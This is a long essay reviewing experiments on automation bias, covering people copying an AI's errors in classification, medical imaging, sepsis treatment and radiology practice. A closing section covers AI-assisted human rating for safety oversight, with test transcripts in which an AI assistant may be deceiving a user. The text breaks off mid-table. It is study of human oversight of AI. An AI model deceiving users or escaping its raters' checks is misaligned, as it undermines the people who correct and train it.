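Habit does not seem to fully explain the lasting errors. People who had got used to glancing at a label might have needed time to start looking carefully at the cells again, which could explain why errors fell when the AI was off. But careless looking should produce mistakes in both directions, and after using the AI, people in the second experiment got 18% of the 40% samples wrong and only 2% of the 60% samples. Habit should also have worn off as people continued alone, but errors in the third experiment showed no clear decline.

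Trust may explain why people followed the labels. In the first two experiments, participants who made more of the AI's errors also rated it as more helpful and accurate, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.64. But they gave these ratings at the end, and someone who had agreed with the AI throughout would naturally think it had been accurate. The correlations disappeared in the third experiment, where 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations. Trust also can't fully explain the errors people made after the AI was off, because there were no labels to trust by then, so people must have carried something over from the first stage.

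People most likely learned a new rule from the AI. The correct dividing line was 50% dark cells, but all of the AI's labels, right and wrong, fit a line somewhere between 30% and 40%. Anyone who adopted that line would misclassify the 40% samples, give the ambiguous samples the same label as those, and still get the 30% samples right, which is close to what people did. Someone who saw the AI contradict the instructions ten times, always on the same kind of sample, might reasonably have concluded that the disease had an exception the instructions left out. The medical students, for example, never found out during the task whether their answers were right.

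These explanations can all be partly true, and the experiments did not vary them separately. Trust could make people pay attention to the labels, and they could then learn the rule by paying attention.

### A small human bias that grows in an AI

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied a similar kind of learning, but started with a bias that came from people. They showed 50 participants sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants classified 53% of all sets that way. They then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

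The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If a picture gave no clue to its label and 53% of the labels were "sad", a network would make the fewest errors by answering "sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training networks on artificial labels with the same 3-point bias toward "sad". The network's bias stayed at 3 points when the labels were otherwise accurate, but it answered "sad" every time when they were otherwise random.

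A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. Their first answers were "sad" 51% of the time in the first block of trials and 61% in the last, because they had learned the network's tendency from earlier sets.

Other groups saw answers from people instead, or heard a false description of where the answers came from. This tested trust directly, because the same answers could come with different descriptions.

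| Source of the answers | Description given to participants | Own answers of "sad" in the last block | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 61% | 33% |
| AI | Another person | 55% | 17% |
| People | AI | 55% | 32% |
| People | Another person | No clear increase | 11% |

Believing that the answers came from an AI made people about two or three times as likely to switch. This belief also contributed to the drift in their own answers, which supports the idea that trust helps people learn an AI's bias. But people also drifted when they thought the AI was a person. The network's answers leaned more strongly towards "sad" than people's did, so people had more of a pattern to learn.

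In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points, and an accurate algorithm improved them. The two effects were equally large relative to where people started, but participants thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one had, which gave them less reason to correct for it.

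Glickman and Sharot also asked Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. Before seeing these pictures, participants chose a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of line-ups of six faces. Afterwards, the figure was 38%. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

Glickman and Sharot call the process a feedback loop, but the face experiment covers only one cycle. The network learned its bias from one group of people and passed it to another, and nobody trained a second network on the second group's answers. With more cycles, the bias might keep growing or level off. People working alone also lost most of their initial bias after the first block, so a network trained on answers from people with more practice would have less bias to amplify.

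### Warnings about the AI's errors

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to help the people overseeing them stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI. A warning is the simplest way to do this. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested several warnings with the tissue task.

In the first experiment, 175 students used the AI. Some had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some nothing about its accuracy. In the second, 198 people recruited online read that AI can reduce human error, and some of them also read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but never had the AI.

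| Experiment and message | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI |
|---|---|---|
| First: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First: no accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| Second: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third: general warning, no AI at any time | 4% | 6% |

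Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could easily be due to chance. The only clear difference between groups appeared in the second half of the stage with the AI, when people who had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those given no figure. In that half, people given no figure followed the AI more and more, while those who had read about its errors did not. No two groups differed reliably after the AI was removed.

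The general warning had a clear effect in the second experiment. In the third, it made almost no difference while the AI was on, and warned people made eight times as many errors as people without the AI. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people afterwards, because only unwarned people then did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI. This is weak evidence, since warned people still made more than twice as many errors as those who had never used the AI and didn't do significantly better than unwarned people. Together, the experiments suggest that a warning probably helps a little, but none showed that it stopped the AI's bias from spreading to ambiguous samples.

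One reason may be that people already had a fair idea of how often the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, those who had not read a figure for its error rate estimated it at 22%, close to the true 17%, and they followed its wrong labels most. They did not know where the errors were. A warning that the AI misreads samples with slightly more light cells than dark ones would have given them that information, but Vicente and Matute did not test one.

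The experiments also can't show the harm warnings can do. People didn't need the AI for this task, so rejecting its correct labels would not have hurt them. On a harder task, a warning might make people reject good advice, as happened when Li, Yang and colleagues told people that an AI's confidence was misleading. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias lowered trust in a fair model.

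### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with criminal cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants read witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence, and a fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. The AI was wrong in a third of the cases.

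Everyone completed two steps for each case. In one, they gave their own judgement with no AI assessment on the screen. In the other, they saw the AI's assessment and either confirmed or changed it. Half the participants judged first and half saw the AI first. In the first experiment, 150 people each judged three cases, choosing a high, medium or low probability of guilt. The AI was wrong in the last case, with these results:

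| Share of people who were right when the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, with no AI assessment on the screen | 66% | 37% |
| Decision to confirm or change the AI's assessment | 43% | 34% |

People who judged the samples before seeing the AI's assessment were much more accurate, but they lost most of this advantage once they saw the AI's mistake. The remaining difference, 43% versus 34%, could be due to chance. In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, those who judged first again made better judgements on their own. But when the AI's assessment was on the screen, only 31% of them were right about all three misleading cases, compared with 30% of those who saw the AI first.

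Few people adopted the AI's wrong verdict. In the first experiment, 10 of the 74 people who judged first did so and 32 were right, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". Agudo and colleagues count "medium" as wrong because the statements pointed clearly one way. But it is also a fairly sensible answer from someone who has just been contradicted by a source that seemed right about the two previous cases. So the AI's errors mostly made people less decisive, which is a milder effect than copying the AI.

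In the first experiment, judging before seeing the AI had a drawback. When the AI was right, 63% of the people who saw it first went on to judge both cases correctly themselves, compared with 35% of those who had to judge first. This difference disappeared in the second experiment, which had more cases and a finer scale.

Judging first has little effect on the final decision, so its use is that it leaves a record of the first judgement. Agudo and colleagues suggest using the AI for a second opinion and giving disagreements to another person or a committee. That would keep the 66% who were right at first from changing their answers to wrong ones, and would preserve their correct judgements as long as whoever settles the disagreements doesn't simply side with the AI.

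Judging each case before seeing the AI's answer also protects people less over a series of cases. Glickman and Sharot's participants gave their own answer to every set of faces before seeing the AI's, and their answers still drifted towards the AI's. In the third tissue experiment of 2023, one group classified 40 samples alone before it had the AI. The group then got 37% of the misleading samples wrong, the same share as people who had used the AI from the start.

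### Early impressions and the effort of correcting

Vicente and Matute kept the AI's errors out of the first samples because they expected a bad first impression to make people more careful. If that is right, showing people some of an AI's failures at the start could help. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the idea on a more realistic task. They asked 2,784 people to each check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The first three figures were all correct for some people and all wrong for others, and four of the remaining seven were wrong for everyone.

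Starting with three wrong figures did not make people meaningfully better at catching errors in the other seven, or more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues suggest that people either already had firm beliefs about AI or checked each figure afresh. Early errors also can't change people's impression of the AI if they go unnoticed, and some kinds were hard to notice. People caught 82% of misspelled numbers but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

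Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer of its correct answers. Accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it. *Bias in the Loop* mentions the missed errors in the abstract of its *Harvard Data Science Review* version, but not that participants rejected fewer correct answers. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no effect.

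Attitudes towards AI mattered more. About 1,200 participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate. This is better evidence about trust than the ratings in the tissue experiments, because people gave their opinions before using the AI. But four of the seven figures were wrong, so people inclined to reject them had an advantage. With an AI that was nearly always right, the same scepticism could have lowered accuracy. The experiment also had no group that extracted the figures without AI, so we can't tell how many of the missed errors were due to copying.

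### What an artificial task can say about real use

Vicente and Matute justify studying an AI that is worse than its users at a task they can do almost perfectly by noting that organisations often introduce AI to save time or money, even when it is no more accurate than their staff. An easy task also makes the AI's influence easier to isolate. Since people alone made almost no errors, nearly every error on the misleading samples must have come from the AI.

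The AI's constant error is a bigger obstacle to applying the results. It made the AI's mistakes easy to notice, which should reduce copying, but also easy to learn, which should make copied errors last longer. Some real systems fail consistently, for example on a group of patients missing from their training data. Many others make scattered errors with no clear pattern. People might follow those errors while using the AI, but they would learn little from them that they could repeat without it.

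People also can't count on catching an AI's worst errors. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants who supervised an algorithm's predictions adjusted 64% of those with small errors and 60% of those with large ones. They also made smaller adjustments when the errors were large.

Laboratory experiments may understate how readily people defer at work. Agudo and colleagues modelled their procedure on RisCanvi, a system that assesses whether prisoners in Catalonia are likely to reoffend. They cite a report that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. That figure includes the cases in which RisCanvi was right, so it does not measure over-reliance. Still, an official with a heavy caseload who has to justify every disagreement has more reason to defer than a volunteer with nine cases to judge.

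Researchers don't yet know how long the errors last. Sessions in the later tissue experiments took about 14 minutes, so people were tested without the AI only a few minutes after using it. Glickman and Sharot also leave open whether the biases they induced would last. People who use the same system at work for months have far more time to absorb its mistakes, but they may also learn from colleagues or from how cases turn out. Vicente and Matute cite a suggestive case from Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians seem to have picked up a model's criteria without meaning to. Experiments that give clinicians misleading predictions can show whether training protects people while they are using the AI. To find out which errors remain afterward, researchers would need to take users of a real system with a known flaw and test them on cases where it fails, weeks after they stopped using it.

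## Nurses and doctors: what misleading predictions do to trained judgement

Most people in the tissue experiments had learned about a made-up disease only minutes earlier. Nurses and doctors have far more knowledge to check an AI's answers against, and experiments suggest that this expertise often protects them from error mirroring, but not reliably. The experiments also suggest that doctors who resist an AI's mistakes may reject much of its good advice.

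### Nurses judging intensive-care patients

At Ohio State University, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to judge how urgently patients needed care. According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), *npj Digital Medicine* published the study in June 2025 as *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. Participants each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and lab results, and the researchers varied what the AI added:

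- nothing
- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations marking the data most relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to emergency patients and low ratings to the others. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants performed 53% to 67% better with the AI's predictions when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

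A loss of more than 100% is possible because the percentages are relative to how well participants told emergencies from other cases without AI. Suppose that, without AI, participants rated their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of three points. A 60% gain would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% loss would close it, and a 120% loss would reverse it, leaving participants slightly more concerned about the other patients than about the emergencies.

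Participants knew enough to avoid some of these errors, because the AI did badly on cases that they handled easily by themselves. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. The display showed the prediction as a solid red bar. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says the bar "swept everything else away."

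The reported gains and losses are for the AI at its best and worst. If every prediction were that good or that bad, the AI would improve average performance as long as it misled people in fewer than about 36% of cases. Even with a better average, it could do serious harm, since one missed emergency may matter more than many slightly better ratings. The researchers therefore propose testing people and AI together on cases that range from the AI's best to its worst.

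The experiment provides little evidence about whether expertise helps, because 97% of the participants were students. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how vulnerable experienced nurses are to misleading predictions.

### Deferring to the AI or thinking differently

The researchers argue in AI Frontiers that the AI's help "appeared to change how nurses think", and that participants neither lacked effort nor consciously left the decision to the AI. Their evidence is that participants did not reliably recognise when predictions were right or wrong. This fits the claim, but it also fits deference, because someone who has decided to trust the AI's predictions won't notice when they are wrong either.

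The annotations are better evidence. When participants saw only annotations, they had no prediction to copy, but their performance still rose and fell in a similar way, though less. Marking some of the data may have drawn their attention away from the rest, which would be a change in how they assessed the patient. But once the red bar was on the screen, the annotations made little difference, which looks more like deference. Both may have happened, and it would help to ask participants to rate each patient before the prediction appeared, or to track where they looked, to separate the two.

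*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, describes a study that tracked readers' eyes as they examined mammograms. The ten readers came from Britain's national breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median share of AI-missed cancers that readers detected fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI.

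Readers' eye movements changed much less. On those cancers, they made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it. Readers may have seen some of the suspicious areas and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them. But these figures are averages, so readers could still have failed to look at the tumour itself.

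Simple copying doesn't explain all the results. On healthy patients for whom the AI raised a false alarm, readers were right 39% of the time with the AI and 21% without it. The tool marked any area with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100, so a low score on a marked area may have reassured readers. Or they may have become less willing to recall patients in the second round, which would cause both more missed cancers and fewer false alarms. Everyone read without the AI first, so the experiment can't separate this change from the AI's influence.

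### Does experience protect radiologists?

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues designed an experiment to compare radiologists with different levels of experience, which RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for breast findings, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group categorised correctly:

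| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 radiologists) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare different mammograms, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done on the same ones without suggestions. The most experienced may have been better at resisting wrong suggestions, or just better at reading mammograms. The similar scores in the first column don't rule out a difference in skill, because a correct suggestion can help a weak reader score as well as a strong one.

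Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had radiologists read the same scans with and without an AI. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless as an aneurysm. The table shows how often readers rated these false findings as certainly not aneurysms:

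| Experience | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with up to a year of neuroradiology | 63% | 23% |
| Qualified radiologists | 60% | 47% |
| Qualified neuroradiologists | 63% | 63% |

Without the AI, all three groups dismissed the false findings about equally often, so reading skill alone can't easily explain why they differed with it, though each group had only three people. The residents also gained the most from the AI. Each of them found all 12 aneurysms with it, but only about 8 on average without it. The specialists already found almost every aneurysm on their own, so they had less reason to take advice.

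Several other experiments suggest that experience protects people from misleading AI predictions. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant breast cases, while advanced residents did as well as before. But *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* found that errors did not differ significantly with experience in mammography, and the British screening readers missed many more cancers with the AI despite their long experience.

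Relying less on an AI doesn't necessarily mean relying on it wisely. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Aubreville (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in samples, first alone and then with AI. Experts who were more experienced or more confident in their abilities relied on it less. Wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of 7%, but the AI improved performance overall, so experts who relied on it less could also have lost some of its benefit.

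### Eight ways a consultation can end

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) offers a way to count both kinds of error. For each case, the method records whether the doctor's first answer, the AI's answer and the doctor's final answer are right (1) or wrong (0), in that order, which gives eight patterns. The counts below come from one of the paper's seven data sets, in which medical professionals assessed potential bleeding in short colonoscopy videos with advice from a simulated AI.

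| Pattern | First answer | AI | Final answer | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 363 |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 4 |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 649 |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | 376 |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 75 |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | 410 |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | 53 |
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | 3,219 |

To beat the AI, the final answers must correct more of its errors than they add. They correct the AI in patterns 101 and 001, and go wrong where it was right in patterns 010 and 110. The same reasoning applies to the doctor's first answers. If each pattern stands for its count, the pair achieves complementarity only if both of these hold:

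- to beat the AI: 101 + 001 > 010 + 110
- to beat the doctor alone: 011 + 001 > 100 + 110

In the bleeding data, the first condition fails because 414 is less than 702, and the second holds because 380 is greater than 128. The doctors were right 73.0% of the time alone and 77.9% with the AI, so they achieved augmentation. They did not achieve complementarity, because the AI alone was right 83.5% of the time.

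If doctors always keep an answer that the AI agrees with, patterns 001 and 110 disappear and the conditions become simpler. The first, which Campagner and colleagues call Human Correction, is 101 > 010, meaning that doctors must be right more often than wrong when they overrule the AI. The second, which they call Algorithmic Correction, is 011 > 100, meaning that the AI must be right more often than wrong when doctors switch to its answer. If the AI is more accurate than the doctor, meeting the first condition guarantees the second.

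### Does a strong AI suppress human correction?

In all seven data sets, clinicians answered first, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The AI was real for the spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions and simulated for the rest. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the counts that Campagner and colleagues report.

| Data set | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Kept right answers against wrong advice | Accepted right advice after a wrong answer |
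|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Potential bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

The last three pairs achieved complementarity, and in all three the doctors alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate and Human Correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI weakens people's efforts to correct it. They suggest slowing users down, for example by having them answer before they see the AI's advice.

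However, the counts don't support this explanation. In the four failures, doctors kept 85% to 91% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. Their main problem was under-reliance, since they accepted only 16% to 41% of the advice that would have corrected them. In the bleeding, knee and heart data, doctors would still have done worse than the AI if they had kept every right answer, because they rejected so much right advice. Resisting all of the AI's mistakes would have closed the gap only in the bowel inflammation data, where the pair was half a point behind the AI.

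Human Correction also gets harder as the AI improves, even if doctors behave as before. In the bleeding data, the AI was right on 1,025 cases that doctors first got wrong, and wrong on 485 that they first got right. The doctors kept their right answers in 410 of those 485 cases, but to satisfy the condition they would also have had to accept the AI's advice on more than 60% of the 1,025. To show that doctors correct an AI less because it is strong, an experimenter would need to give them stronger and weaker versions on the same cases and compare how often they catch its errors.

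The colorectal data show that people can copy many of an AI's errors and still achieve complementarity. Doctors gave up 36% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, the highest share in any of the data sets. They changed only 3% of their right answers when the AI agreed with them, so second thoughts can't explain most of those changes. But they also accepted 77% of the advice that would have corrected them, which more than made up for the right answers they lost.

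The gain was largest for the spinal X-rays, at 9 points over the doctors alone, but only seven orthopaedists took part. Their data contain 288 judgements, although seven people judging 12 images once each would produce 84. The knee and heart data also contain more judgements than the stated numbers of doctors and cases imply. Doctors may have judged the same images more than once, which would make the counts weaker evidence of how other doctors would behave.

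### Using poor advice as a starting point

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a decision with more options than yes or no. They gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asked them to choose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had already rated every possible choice. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice, and withheld the advice on one case to measure unaided performance.

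| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did better with one recommendation (56.3%) than without any advice (47.1%), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). They also did far better than if they had always followed the recommendation, but that comparison is less useful because physicians who ignored it would have done far better too.

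Some evidence suggests that physicians adapted the advice. The researchers placed the treatments on a grid, with fluids on one axis and drugs on the other. When the recommendation was poor, physicians who saw it chose a neighbouring treatment 39% of the time, compared with 26% without advice (p = 0.09). When it was good, they chose a neighbouring treatment less often than unaided physicians. But overall, they chose the exact treatment the AI recommended about 19 points more often than unaided physicians, with no significant difference between good and poor recommendations. So they seem to have copied some bad advice and improved on some of it. They could adapt the advice because a poor treatment plan can still be close to a good one, which isn't true of a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question.

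### Growing agreement in a hospital system

Most of these experiments cover few cases over a short period. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers years of real use. It tracks 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. A large academic health system introduced an AI at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologists' queue and displays an orange alert with the suspicious area marked.

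In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the figure then levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists learned when to trust the AI or stopped checking it, since either could explain the fall.

Suppose that 85 of every 100 scans the AI flags really show a clot and 15 are false alarms. The following hypothetical results match the hospital's rejection rates:

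| | Real clots rejected | False alarms rejected | Total rejected | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 18 | 12 | 30 | 79 |
| Later, after learning | 0 | 12 | 12 | 97 |
| Later, after ceasing to check | 10 | 2 | 12 | 77 |

Radiologists who had learned when to trust the AI would be right on 97 of the flagged scans, while those who had stopped checking would be right on 77, slightly fewer than in the first year. Both groups would agree with the AI 88% of the time. Agreement could also rise because radiologists had learned the AI's mistaken criteria, as people did in the tissue experiments, or because the AI raised fewer false alarms as the mix of patients changed.

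How often radiologists agreed with the AI reveals little about how they used its alerts. Those who moved their cursor over only 8% of the alerts agreed with the AI's positive findings 81% of the time, as did those who moved it over 45%. Radiologists in between agreed 91% of the time. The 8% group may have been bypassing the AI, and the 45% group may have been checking it closely. Experience had no clear relationship with agreement, but that doesn't show whether experienced radiologists were better at spotting the AI's errors.

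Other outcomes don't settle the question either. Patients' death rates were roughly unchanged after the AI arrived, but that measure is too broad to rule out some additional missed clots. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours, but that includes waiting time, so it doesn't show how carefully anyone looked at the images.

Follow-up scans within 30 days are available for only 3.8% of the patients whose first scan involved the AI. Where the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not report, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot in the meantime.

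Independent experts could find out what the radiologists learned by rereading a random sample of scans from each year without seeing the AI's output or the original report. This would show how many of the AI findings that radiologists rejected were real clots, and how many of those they accepted were false alarms. The sample should include scans on which the AI found nothing. Radiologists agreed with about 97% of those results throughout, but most of these patients presumably had no clot, so agreement could be that high even if radiologists missed many of the clots that the AI missed.

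## Rating AI behaviour for safety: help that makes human errors resemble the model's

AI developers also pay people to judge AI systems themselves, deciding whether a chatbot's statement is true, a robot's plan is safe or an assistant is deceiving its user. Developers use these raters' answers to train and test models, so when raters share a model's mistake, training can reward the model for making it. Rating gets harder as AI outputs become longer and more complex. One proposed solution, which researchers at Google DeepMind call amplified oversight, is to have an AI help the raters. This can only work if raters still catch that AI's mistakes after seeing its output.

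### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini chatbot had given users. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

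The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters without help were right on 75.1%, and a majority vote of the raters who saw each sentence was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on only 60.5% and the majority vote on 71.3%. Using the raters' answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%, 1.6 points above the AI alone (p = 0.012).

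The researchers then tried to make raters more accurate on those 280 sentences, where the AI was worse than the people it was supposed to help. They split raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters in three of the groups. (The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.)

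| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts gained the most when the AI was right, but they did much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong (p < 0.001). Since a sentence could only be accurate or inaccurate, their extra mistakes matched the AI's. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations gained eight points when the AI was right and did no measurably worse when it was wrong.

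Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have been useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. The AI's verdict was wrong on four in ten of these sentences, but it could still have found the right web pages. Showing the quotations without the verdict gave raters the results of the AI's search and made them draw their own conclusions. The selection of quotations seems to have mattered too, because search results alone made no clear difference, even though raters spent the longest on them. Showing raters an argument for each verdict didn't help either. That display was twice as long as any other, and raters may have ignored it.

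The evidence that quotations help is much weaker than the evidence that showing reasoning and verdicts does harm when the AI is wrong. Of the nine kinds of help, only the quotations with search results significantly improved overall accuracy, and their p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after the usual correction for nine comparisons. The overall difference between the last two rows of the table could also be chance. Raters who saw the verdicts still followed the wrong ones even when the researchers offered to double their hourly pay for being right at least 80% of the time.

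### When practice replaced the help

In a further round, more raters saw the search results and quotations, and their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining their answers with the AI's gave 91.3% over the whole set, compared with 89.3% for the earlier raters who had no help.

Some of that two-point gain probably came from practice, because the further round was open to everyone who had taken part before. In the last round, unaided individual raters were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%, which is about as much improvement as the quotations had given the earlier group. Combined accuracy was now almost the same with quotations (90.5%) as without them (90.3%). Showing everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, lowered raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

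Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cutoff by looking at the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which tends to make a rule look better than it is. The last round gave a similar gain with new ratings and the same cutoff, but it reused the sentences and the AI's answers, so it didn't test the cutoff on new material.

### Questions that only people got right

Jain later led two studies covering a wider range of tasks, the second at Sampura Research, a nonprofit whose founders left Google DeepMind to work on combining human and AI judgement, as they explain in *Sampura Research Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment*. The three studies therefore build on one another but are not independent checks.

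Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether the fact-checking result extends to other tasks. They collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including factual questions, graduate-level science, long stories and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and the 420 human raters were recruited online and could search the web. The researchers dropped one source that the AI nearly always got right and set aside 40% of the remaining items for tuning, which left 952 for testing.

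| | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 390 | 41.0% |
| Only the AI right | 266 | 27.9% |
| Only the raters' majority right | 85 | 8.9% |
| Neither right | 211 | 22.2% |

The AI scored 68.9% and the raters 49.9%. Perfect choices between the two would have scored 77.8%, so the opportunity was 8.9 points over the AI alone. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or four items. The study was far too small to detect such a gain. The researchers estimated that it had a 5.4% chance of doing so, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm if there were no gain. The result is therefore compatible with both no benefit and a somewhat larger one.

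The rule gained so little because it sent only nine of the 85 useful items to the raters. On the other 76, the AI's average confidence was 70%, not far below its 77% to 81% on items it got right. Even a cutoff chosen using the test answers would have scored only 69.5%. The problem was worst for the deception transcripts, which made up a third of the useful items but only a fifth of the test. On these, the AI's confidence had an AUC of about 0.5, so it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Better calibration can't fix this, for the same reason it couldn't help Anna, who was equally confident in every answer.

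### Help that worked only when the AI was right

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the items where the AI was least confident, 122 of which were in the test set. One kind showed raters the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%.

| | Without help | With two candidate answers | Gain | p |
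|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points | 0.006 |
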